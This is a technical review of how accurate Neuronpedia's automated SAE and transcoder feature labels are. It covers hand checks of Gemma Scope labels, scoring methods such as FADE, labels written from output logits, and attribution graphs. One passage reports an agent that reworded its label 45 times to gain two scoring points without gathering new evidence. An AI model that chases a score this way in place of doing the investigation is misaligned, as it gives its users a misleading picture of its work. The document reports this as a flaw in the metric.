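Some labels are plainly faulty. Site staff have used Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* method on Gemma Scope 2, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the explainer. The prompt specifies 3 to 20 words and prohibits lists of tokens. One of the resulting labels is just "M", and another is "Mistborn, Stature, blowers". The stored label for feature 262094 in layer 5 of Gemma 3 27B is thousands of characters of the explainer's working notes, which cover the prompt's rules and several ideas but end before reaching an answer. These are recent entries from one run and don't show how common such failures are. Anyone who glanced at that last label would have rejected it, so probably nobody looked at it before it went into the database.

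### How labels reach research without their pages

A visitor to a feature page can compare the label with the examples below it. Many users never make this comparison, because Neuronpedia offers several ways to use a label without opening the page.

Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features by how close each label is in meaning to the query. Its *Llama3.1-8B* page offers this search across the whole site or within one release, model or SAE. Unlike the word search on Hussein and colleagues' map, a search for "citrus" should also find a feature labelled "lemons and oranges", but it still fails if the label is wrong. A second kind of search avoids this problem. The user enters some text, and the site runs the model on it and returns the features that were most active.

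Programs can also request the data directly through Neuronpedia's API. Adding a few characters to a feature's address returns the contents of its page in a form that software can read. By June 2025 the site had reached a record of 100,000 such requests a day. Researchers who need more can download the public data in bulk, including labels, and load it into a private copy of Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia warns contributors that their labels may be included in these downloads, since the site's purpose is to provide data for research. Later corrections to a label on the main site won't appear in a private copy unless its owner downloads the data again.

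Researchers can also embed a feature page in an article or website. They choose separately whether to include the label, the activations and the test field, so they can show readers the label without any of the evidence for it.

Labels probably have the most influence in attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others while a model produced one output token. Anthropic developed the technique, and Neuronpedia now makes the graphs on request. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had already generated almost 5,000. At that point the tool worked for Gemma 2 2B and used features from transcoders. Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they reproduce what a layer computes instead of the activity at one point in the model.

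When a user moves the cursor over a feature in a graph, its label appears. For layers 16 to 25, the default labels come from a newer method, which also gives the explainer the top logits and tells it to use as few words as possible. Lin wanted short labels partly because the graphs have little room. One feature's label went from a 23-word description under the old method to "sounds". Lin thought the old description was partly inaccurate as well as long, so the change may have been an improvement. But a user who follows a path through the graph reads the labels as steps in the model's reasoning, and one wrong label can change what the path appears to mean. Users can click on a feature to see its details, but they have little reason to when the label seems to make sense.

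### The case for the platform

The main argument for Neuronpedia is speed and access. Without it, a researcher who wants to look at one feature has to download the model and the SAE, run a large amount of text through both and build a way to view the results. Lin and Bloom argued in 2024 that this was enough work to put people off even for GPT-2 small. On Neuronpedia, the researcher can look up the feature in a few seconds, for free and without a GPU (the type of chip that runs these models). Neuronpedia describes its role as doing "everything else" so that researchers can do research. Heavy users of the API can ask for a higher limit, also free of charge.

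Lin explained that labels help people understand a feature quickly "without having to read its top activations or top logits", but conceded that there are "many times when auto-interp [automatic labelling] fails to accurately label a feature". Lin also warned that the newer method might miss subtle patterns in longer passages, though no example had turned up yet. Neuronpedia has kept trying alternatives, and in 2026 it reported that a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into text, sometimes produced reasonable labels for SAE features.

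The site deserves credit for being this open. It also lets people check a label, since the page names the explainer and puts the examples, the top logits and a live test in one place. Lin and Bloom added the live test because they knew top-activating examples can be misleading. A researcher can test a "citrus fruit" label by typing in a few sentences about lemons and a few about apples, and can learn more this way than from most stored scores.

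The weakness is that the warnings are kept apart from the labels. Lin's admission is in a blog post, while the labels appear in search results, exports and graphs. The closest thing to a warning on the feature pages is "No Scores", which a newcomer could easily take to mean that the label is new, when it means that nobody has tested it. Labels save time by letting people skip the examples, but people who skip them are the least likely to notice a mistake.

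### Other public collections

Neuronpedia is the largest of several sources of public labels. Transluce, a research lab, has published machine-written descriptions of neurons, which it uses in a tool for studying a model's behavior. The tool uses the descriptions to find and group related neurons and change their activity together. For example, a user can edit the group associated with a misleading cue in the prompt. Accurate labels matter more here than in browsing, because they determine which neurons the tool changes. Huang and colleagues found little support for using OpenAI's GPT-2 XL labels in this way, but Transluce's labels come from a later method, so that result does not show how well they work.

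*Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the company uses SAE features to study and influence Meta's Llama 3. Neuronpedia now also hosts Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and has run its own labelling methods on it. One of the SAE's features appears on *np_max-act*, Neuronpedia's page for a method designed to produce very short labels. The feature is labelled "many", which could refer to the word itself or to any large quantity.

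## Hand checks of labels for Gemma models

Few of Neuronpedia's labels have scores, so the most direct way to judge their quality is to take a sample and read the examples behind each label. A few groups have done this for Google's Gemma models. Their estimates of the share of good labels range from about one in nine to about three in five, partly because they sampled different dictionaries and partly because they defined a good label differently.

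### 200 features from Gemma Scope 2

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the lowest estimate, in *SAEVerbalizer*. They wanted reliable labels for training a model to write new ones. They picked 200 features at random from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of about 262,000, trained on layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, and read the top-activating examples for each. For 155 of the features, the examples had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's labels were accurate for 23 of the other 45.

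A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for a share $p$ found in $n$ cases is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This puts the share of features with no pattern (77.5 per cent) between 72 and 83 per cent, and the share with both a clear pattern and an accurate label (11.5 per cent) between 7 and 16 per cent. Of the 45 features with a clear pattern, 51 per cent had accurate labels, but with so few cases the true figure could be from 37 to 66 per cent.

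In the sample, 22 clear features had wrong labels, which are explainer errors that a better explainer could fix. A better explainer would not help in the other 155 cases, where there was no pattern to find. Either the SAE has not isolated a single concept, or the feature has a meaning that its top examples don't reveal. The two kinds of failure look the same on Neuronpedia, because the site can show a fluent label for a feature whether or not its examples have anything in common.

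The explainer was probably Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up labels in another Gemma 3 dictionary and found that this model had written all of them from top-activating examples. Other explainers make similar mistakes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined a sample of failed predictions and found a feature that is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but whose Neuronpedia label begins "technical terms and phrases".

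Meng and colleagues checked one dictionary, and they do not report how many people judged each feature or how often they agreed. This matters because experts disagree on such judgments. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to sort features from a 16,384-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had three labels, two of them from Neuronpedia. The researchers' agreement was between 0.48 and 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mainly over whether a feature was well explained or just noisy.

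Each of the three researchers gave final verdicts by hand on only about 100 features, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. On that basis, 45 to 51 per cent of the features were well explained, 43 to 46 per cent were noisy, and only 5 to 9 per cent had a clear pattern that the labels didn't describe. The classifier was unreliable. Its verdicts had an average F1 of 0.23 to 0.29 against a reference set, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the verdicts made by hand. But all three researchers found, as Meng and colleagues had, that noisy features were a much bigger problem than bad labels.

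The order in which people read the evidence also affected their verdicts. One researcher read a summary of the labels before the examples. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The researcher searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels, but then looked more closely and found phrases that fit, such as "citation omitted". The same researcher reversed two other verdicts in this way, while the two who read the examples first had no such reversals.

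### Fifty labels from delphi

Parkhamchuk and Payne got a more favorable result with a stricter standard. They used delphi, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer, to label the first 50 of about 16,000 features in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activations, be no longer than two short sentences, hold for edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any obvious effect on the model's output. Nineteen labels (38 per cent) failed at least one of these criteria.

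| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Lists individual tokens and misses a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input of an apparent output feature | 7 | Describes input text for a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature active on tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Takes 89 words to describe a pattern that a person described in 14 |

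If the first 50 features were a random sample, the interval for the failure rate would be 25 to 51 per cent. Only two labels were plainly false. The 38 per cent failure rate reflects a strict standard, because a reader who wanted only a rough idea of each feature might accept the three long-winded labels and some of the seven with the wrong scope. The rate also depends on the judgment of the two people who chose the criteria.

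### Why the experts' labels scored lower

To get better labels, Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, also running on Claude Haiku 4.5, that could test its guesses on new text, strengthen a feature to see what the model would write, and revise its label. They also had interpretability researchers write labels using Neuronpedia's examples, its live test and its steering tool. They had scores for all three kinds of label for 27 features.

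| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts' labels scored best on only one feature, although the experts wrote them to meet all five criteria and Parkhamchuk and Payne considered them the better descriptions. Almost all of the gap in scores comes from detection and fuzzing, in which a language model has to apply the label as a rule. The experts scored nearly as well on embedding, which only compares the label's meaning with that of each snippet.

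The "so far" feature shows how a fuller label can lose. The experts' label, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 per cent on detection, against 97.5 per cent for delphi's simpler "so far". Suppose that half the test snippets were active. A score of 97.5 per cent is then possible only if the scorer, using delphi's label, recognised at least 95 per cent of the active snippets, since even with no false alarms

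$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 + 1.00) = 0.975$$

Nearly all the active snippets must therefore have contained "so far". The two extra phrases could have added at most 2.5 points to the experts' score, because at most one active snippet in twenty needed them. But the experts' label also names "so far", so a scorer that applied it correctly would have accepted every snippet that fitted delphi's label. To get down to 59 per cent with no false alarms, the scorer must have recognised only 18 per cent of the active snippets:

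$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.18 + 1.00) = 0.59$$

The scorer either rejected about four in five of the snippets that the label covered or marked a great many snippets as containing these phrases when they did not. In both cases, most of the loss came from the scorer's failure to apply a label with several clauses, not from a fault in the label.

Taking their results as a whole, Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest instead that many features have no clean one-sentence description, so the SAE limits how well any method can score. They call the evidence for this weak, but the explanation does fit some of their data. The best score any method reached averaged 92 per cent on features whose activity was concentrated on a single token and 77 per cent on the most diffuse ones, although each group had only five features. The explanation doesn't fit the "so far" feature, where a nearly perfect score was possible, or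 a feature for which the experts' label scored about 30 per cent on detection. That score is well below chance, so the scorer must have been consistently misapplying the label.

The agent's behavior suggests that optimising for these scores can encourage rewording labels instead of investigating further. On one feature, it rephrased its label 45 times to try to gain two points, without gathering any new evidence. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels became more like delphi's. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both delphi and the agent.

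There were only 27 features and one scorer, and a stronger model might have handled the experts' labels better. No one checked whether other people found those labels more useful. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did test a different set of labels on people. Three people read a label and two similar texts, only one of which activated the feature, and tried to pick that text. With labels from the best method, they were right for 43.67 of 50 features on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing. So people can learn a good deal from machine-written labels about when a feature is active, enough to distinguish between similar texts in most cases.

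### Labels from five examples, tested on the next ten

The LessWrong post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* describes a small 2026 experiment that produced much worse scores. It used 40 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, again of about 262,000 features, for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote labels from each feature's five strongest examples. Using these labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to distinguish the next ten examples from snippets that had activated other features. Average detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. On the embedding test, about 40 per cent of the labels were closer in meaning to the inactive snippets than to the active ones. A second set of labels, based on a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activity, did no better.

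According to the post, the problem is that labels are written from one set of examples and tested on another. For one feature, the top three examples are about selling on the website Redbubble, which is what the label describes. The fourth resembles a honey shop's FAQ, the seventh is a software release note, and the eighth is about an Indian bandit. A label based on the first five was bound to do badly on the rest.

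But the sixth to fifteenth strongest examples are still near the top of the feature's range, so a feature with one clear meaning should still show it there. Most of these features may have had no clear meaning. If 11.5 per cent of labels were accurate, as in the sample from layer 31, and each of those scored 0.9 while the rest scored 0.5, the average would be 0.55, which is close to chance. An average over 40 features can't show whether a few labels are good or all of them are poor.

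### FADE's four measures

A single score can't show what is wrong with a label, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

**Clarity** tests whether the label is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. GPT-4o mini writes texts that fit the label, and the software compares the feature's activation on one of them, $a_c$, with its activation on a piece of ordinary text, $a_n$:

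$$\text{clarity} = \big|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

A clarity of 1 means complete separation, and 0 means none. **Responsiveness** uses the same formula on real text, after GPT-4o mini has judged which passages clearly express the labelled concept and which do not. **Purity** is the average precision on those passages. It falls when the feature is also strongly active on text without the concept. **Faithfulness** tests the effect on the model's output. The software has the model continue some text while it sets the feature to various strengths, and GPT-4o mini judges what share of the continuations contain the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength, then

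$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Ordinary sentences about belts don't activate it, so clarity is low. The text that does activate it contains the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. A test using only real text would not have revealed the problem.

Puri and colleagues scored labels for 1,000 random features from each of two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared Neuronpedia's labels with their own.

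| Dictionary and labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 16,000 features, new labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 65,000 features, new labels | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

A clarity of 0.43 means that a text written to fit the label activates the feature more strongly than ordinary text roughly 72 per cent of the time. Neuronpedia's labels are therefore informative, but many are too vague for a reader to predict what will activate the feature. The new labels did better on the first three measures. Some of that advantage may come from the test itself, because Puri and colleagues had used FADE to refine their prompt.

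The judge is also a language model, so its mistakes can affect these scores. Puri and colleagues examined some features themselves. One responds to strings of random letters, but Neuronpedia labels it as detecting JavaScript code. Another responds to line breaks. Neuronpedia displays the right examples for it but labels it "function definitions in a programming context". The new method's label, about mathematical expressions, is also wrong, because the method had split its text into single sentences, which removed the line breaks.

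### Features that miss part of their own concept

Clarity may be low because the label is wrong, or because the label is right but the feature is inactive on much of the text it should respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolated the second cause by not using labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. For a feature that responds to "watermelon", the new texts included one about a woman who craved watermelon while pregnant. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

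In a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. An accurate label for such a feature would still mislead anyone who assumed that the concept was absent whenever the feature was inactive. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which greatly overstates the result.

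The generated texts may not have been similar to the real examples. To check, annotators compared new texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text had come from. They rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it. The sample included only 62 failed texts, and at least one annotator was a co-author.

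The method's main limit is that it can test only some features. Tian and colleagues required each feature to have at least 15 examples in two million tokens, and they dropped any feature that was often inactive on shortened versions of its examples. Only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed, so the results provide little evidence about rare features or those that depend on long contexts.

They also tried adding automatic labels to the examples in the prompt, but this made the generated text less likely to activate the feature than using the examples alone. They think some labels were too general.

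A feature can have low sensitivity because a second feature takes over part of its concept. Kim and colleagues report a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both features had accurate labels, and the gap became visible only when a researcher compared them.

### Why the estimates differ

| Check | Dictionary | Judge | Result |
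|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, layer 31, 262,000 features | People | 11.5% had a clear pattern and an accurate label |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31, 16,000 features | Three experts and a classifier | 45–51% well explained |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 16,000 features | People | 62% met all five criteria |
| *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* | Gemma 3 27B, layer 41, 262,000 features | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average score near chance |

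Dictionary size is the most obvious difference, since the two worst results come from the two largest dictionaries. Neuronpedia's labels also had lower clarity in the 65,000-feature dictionary than in the 16,000-feature one. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to put into words. Average sensitivity also fell with size, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million. But these changes are much smaller than the gap between 62 and 11.5 per cent, so size is unlikely to explain all of it.

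Label quality also varies by layer, and Meng and colleagues may have hand-checked an unusually bad one. After their hand check, they had a language model filter Neuronpedia's labels for four layers of Gemma 3 27B, using dictionaries of the same size. Layer 16 yielded more than 50,000 acceptable labels, at least 19 per cent of the dictionary. Layer 31 was the only one of the four that yielded too few for a 24,000-label training set, so at most about 10 per cent of its dictionary had acceptable labels. That is close to their hand count of 11.5 per cent, but the variation between layers means the hand count should not be generalised to Gemma Scope 2 as a whole.

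The standards differ too. Parkhamchuk and Payne had no category for features without a pattern, which was by far the most common verdict in the Gemma Scope 2 sample. They also tested new labels from Claude Haiku 4.5, while Meng and colleagues tested labels already on Neuronpedia. No one has checked several dictionaries by hand against a single standard, so we cannot tell how much each of these differences contributes.

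Meng and colleagues found that good labels in Gemma Scope 2 were more common among low-numbered features. They link this to the Matryoshka method used to train these SAEs, which makes the earliest features reconstruct the model's activity both on their own and together with the rest. Someone who spot-checks features 0, 1 and 2 will therefore tend to see better labels than they would in a random sample.

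## Features whose labels describe the wrong side of the model

At every token, a language model calculates a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Many features are most clearly described by the kind of text that activates them, but an output feature is most clearly described by the tokens it makes more likely. An explainer that sees only activating text will tend to label an output feature by what comes before those tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne found this fault in seven of the 50 delphi labels they checked.

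In June 2025 Lin announced np_max-act-logits, a new labelling method for Neuronpedia intended partly to correct this problem. The two main examples in the announcement were transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B.

### "Say 8" and "cities"

Gemini 2.0 Flash, using Neuronpedia's older method (the modified version of OpenAI's), labelled feature 14110 in layer 20 "bracketed citation numbers within texts". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, gave it much the same label. But in the top examples, the token right after the strongest activation is always an 8, and the new method's label on Neuronpedia is "say number 8".

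Feature 5943 in layer 21 previously had the label "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code". Neuronpedia lists ten cities, including Nairobi, London and Dublin, as the output tokens this feature promotes most (its top logits). The new label is "cities".

The label "cities" is based on the feature's effect on the model's output, whereas "say number 8" is based on the stored text, where the feature is active just before an 8. That feature's top logits are code fragments and archaic spellings such as "Majefty", which, as Lin noted, have nothing to do with 8. A feature active just before an 8 plausibly helps the model predict it, perhaps through the five later layers, whose effects the top logits leave out. Only an intervention on the feature could confirm this. The feature is also active on 4.6 per cent of tokens, far more often than an 8 could come next, so the label describes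 its strongest activations at best.

"Cities" has a different problem. Without the word "say", a reader will assume that the feature is active on the names of cities.

### What the newer method shows the explainer

Neuronpedia describes np_max-act-logits as an attempt to replicate the labelling that Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. It works as follows:

1. The software finds the token with the highest activation in each top example and takes 24 tokens of text around it.
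2. It lists these peak tokens, and separately lists the tokens that come immediately after them.
3. It adds the feature's ten top logits.
4. The explainer looks for a pattern in this evidence. If the tokens in the second list have one, it answers "say" followed by the pattern.
5. The prompt asks for a very short answer, with examples of padding to avoid, and the software tidies the result.

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote every label in the table below, so the labels differ mainly because of the method, though a model can also word a label differently from one run to the next.

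| Feature | Older method | np_max-act-logits | Top logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, no. 14110 | "bracketed citation numbers within texts" | "say number 8" | Code fragments, archaic spellings |
| Layer 21, no. 5943 | "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code" | "cities" | Names of cities |
| Layer 21, no. 11060 | Sound effects in *The Six Million Dollar Man* and *The Bionic Woman* | "sounds" | "sounds", "noises", "loud" |
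| Layer 20, no. 15676 | "phrases describing the relationship between two or more people or things" | say "one" | "another", "one", and "each other" in Vietnamese and Dutch |
| Layer 21, no. 5916 | "mentions of North Carolina cities, especially when preceded by 'such as'" | "NC locations and news articles" | Mostly code fragments |

The new label for the sound feature is clearly better. Its Neuronpedia page also has a label that GPT-4o mini wrote with the older method. That label mentions sounds but not television shows, so changing only the explainer would also have removed the worst of the error. For feature 15676, neither label is quite right. The top logits on Neuronpedia suggest that the feature promotes "one another" and "each other" in several languages. The older label describes a mutual relationship, while the newer one covers only the first word of the English phrase.

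Top logits can also mislead an explainer. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a May 2025 version of the older method, already included them. With it, GPT-4o mini labelled the North Carolina feature "technical terms and code-related phrases", probably because the feature's top logits look like code.

Lin worried that the new method might miss subtle patterns because it is brief and often relies on lists of tokens instead of their full context. Two features on Neuronpedia may be examples. The label of one changed from "phrases describing a physical reaction to horror" to "in", and neither version has a score. The label of the other changed from "references to music, music culture, storms, and instrumentation" to "random diverse topics". The second change may be an improvement, since music and storms have little in common and the feature may have no clear meaning.

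### Labels written from the output side

Lin's examples show that evidence about the output can help, but not how often it does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on several thousand features, comparing ordinary labels, written from activating text, with two kinds of label written from a feature's effects.

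The first kind, VocabProj, needs no text at all. The last step of a language model multiplies its internal activity by a matrix $W_U$ to get one logit per token in the vocabulary. VocabProj applies the same step to the feature's own direction $v_f$:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling. The highest entries of $w$ correspond to the tokens that the feature directly promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, received the top and bottom 50 tokens. The second kind, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages, fixes the feature at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits change most. TokenChange therefore also measures the feature's effects through later layers.

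Each label then went through two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's peak activation was higher on average for the first five. In the output test, the model continued prompts such as "I think that" with the feature set to various strengths. Gemini read these continuations alongside two sets made with other, randomly chosen features, and picked the set that best matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of being right by guessing.

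The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test, with the input test first. Residual-stream features come from the running total of activity that passes between layers, and MLP features come from the part of each layer that contains its neurons. For the SAE features, the labels from activating text were the ones already on Neuronpedia.

| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream SAEs | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
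|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, evidence pooled | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

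Labels from activating text did better than TokenChange and VocabProj labels on every input test, but mostly worse on the output tests. The exception was the output test on Llama's residual-stream features, where they did as well as TokenChange and better than VocabProj. On the output test for Gemma's MLP features, they scored 35.1 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found when they intervened on GPT-2 XL's neurons. The input scores are not comparable between SAE features and neurons, because an SAE feature is often inactive on all ten sentences and Gur-Arieh and colleagues count the resulting tie as a failure.

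Combining the evidence helped most for Gemma's residual-stream features, where it raised the input score by 10 points and the output score by about 8 over the best single method. Some of the input gain may come from longer labels, which give Gemini more chances to write a sentence with at least one activating token. Joining three finished labels instead worked less well on the input tests, and for Gemma's MLP features it did far worse than using activating text alone.

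Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy and that their methods are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. VocabProj is also less reliable in early layers, and neither output method works well for features that words don't express, such as one that tracks position in a text.

Output evidence can help find activating text for features that have none on record. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features classed as dead in Neuronpedia's data and made prompts from their output labels and tokens. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features but only 9 per cent of the MLP ones. Each feature had 1,600 chances to activate, so one activation is weak evidence that its label was right, but it shows that the feature was not dead.

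### Can one label serve both purposes?

One feature in the same study is active on text about bidding and competition, and the tokens it promotes most are "war" in several languages. Either "bidding" or "war" alone would be an incomplete label, because the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 Gemma Scope features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels matched for 41 per cent of the features, and for 23 per cent the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the other 36 per cent, the labels described different aspects of the feature, including 13 per cent where they had no clear relation to each other.

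Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found more disagreement between what activates a feature and what it promotes. They built an agent that writes a label for each, and a third for the connection between them. Of 215 Gemma Scope features with good labels on both sides, only 29.3 per cent had the same meaning on each. Another 63.7 per cent had different but related meanings, such as one that is active on "tourism" and promotes destinations like Malibu and Puglia. The remaining 7 per cent had no established connection. One of these is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

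The two estimates differ partly because the researchers defined a match differently. Many readers would accept "tourism" as a rough label for both sides of the tourism feature, but that label would be much less useful to someone who wanted to strengthen the feature and needed to know that the model would start naming resorts.

A single short label therefore works for perhaps a third of these features, or up to two thirds if a broad topic is enough. For the rest, a database should store two labels, one for each side. Adding a label from VocabProj would take little computation, but the full agent used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, or about 12 billion for a dictionary of 16,384 features. Liu and colleagues also let the agent revise its labels against the same measures used to grade it, which gave it an advantage over the simpler methods they compared it with.

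### Labelling whole attribution graphs

The difference between the two sides matters most in attribution graphs, where a reader needs to know whether a feature represents Texas or makes the model answer "Texas". In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini label the features in a graph and sort them into named groups, a job that can take a researcher one or two hours. For each feature, they gave the model five activating examples from Neuronpedia, the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, and the prompt used to generate the graph.

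Under the instructions, activating text is the main evidence for a label. Output tokens count only if they form a clear pattern, and the prompt is used to settle ambiguities. A label may begin with "say" only if the same concept consistently follows the activating token. For example, one feature is active on words such as "in" and "from" before place names and promotes "Washington" and "Beijing", so it is labeled "say capital city". The grouping step keeps "say X" features separate from features for X itself.

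Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs whose features people had grouped by hand. They limited GPT-5 mini to the 50 most influential features, which gave groups of similar size. A scorer shown ten feature labels then picked the one that belonged to a given group 80.8 per cent of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups and 66.6 per cent for the human groups. This comparison favors GPT-5 mini, because it had formed its groups from the same kind of labels. When the scorer had to match groups with activating text instead, the two scored almost the same, at 81.7 and 81.8 per cent. Random groups scored 54.7 per cent.

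A second experiment used 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In 97 of the graphs, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate state or country. GPT-5 mini had seen the prompt and could have guessed what to look for, but Patel and colleagues also intervened on the groups. Suppressing a group made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening it made the answer more likely. These interventions give much better evidence that the labels had identified something the model uses than a detection score does.

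The method failed on arithmetic, where its group names were accurate enough for a scorer to use but revealed almost nothing about how the model adds. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact digits and one for the rough size of the answer. In graphs for about 200 additions, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to surface tokens, such as a particular digit. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87 per cent on the feature-label test and 70 per cent on the text test.

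### How to cite a label

A feature's public label can change when Neuronpedia adopts a new method or uses a different explainer model, even though the feature stays the same. Using the np_max-act-logits method, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled feature 4278 in layer 25 "Citations and numbers", while the newer GPT-5 mini labelled it "say '8'". The older model's label is probably closer, because the feature's top logits include "Eight", "Nine", "Seven" and "Fourteen", and the feature is active on 23 per cent of tokens.

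The page for feature 14110 still lists the old label first, while attribution graphs show the newer one by default. Two people who look up the feature on the same day can therefore see different descriptions of it.

Anyone who cites a label should give the feature's model, layer and number, the labeling method, the explainer, and the date they looked the label up. Even these details may not be enough to reproduce the label, since *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the exact procedure behind Neuronpedia's descriptions does not seem to be documented in detail.

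Liu and colleagues follow part of this practice when they compare their labels with Neuronpedia's. They mark which labels were made from activating text alone and which also drew on top logits. Neuronpedia labels one feature "Currency and exchange rates", but the feature promotes words such as "Somalia" and "Mexican". That label was made from activating text alone, so the explainer was not given the words the feature promotes.

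## Neuronpedia's stored scores and a rule that never reads the label

A method name and a date show where a label came from, but not whether it is accurate. The few Neuronpedia labels that have a score are the exception, since the score is meant to measure accuracy. Chen asked whether a scorer needs the label to do well. If a simple rule that never reads the label can get as many answers right as the scorer, a high score on the same snippets is no evidence that the label is accurate.

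Researchers in language understanding found a similar problem in 2018. In one common test, a program reads two sentences and decides how they are related, for example whether the second follows from the first. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence got far more answers right than always giving the most common answer would have, because the people who wrote the sentences had left patterns in their wording. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports scores for the same kind of classifier on ten datasets and recommends publishing such a score with every new dataset.

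Chen's rules use even less information. They depend only on how the software built each test item, such as how many tokens it marked, and not on the text or the label.

### How the software builds a fuzzing test

Chen's main data are the verdicts on marked tokens in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The software prepares the 20 active and five inactive snippets of a typical run as follows:

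1. It finds the feature's strongest activation in each active example and cuts a window of 17 tokens around it. In 91.3 per cent of cases this peak is on the ninth token, the centre of the window.
2. It marks every token in the window whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the peak.
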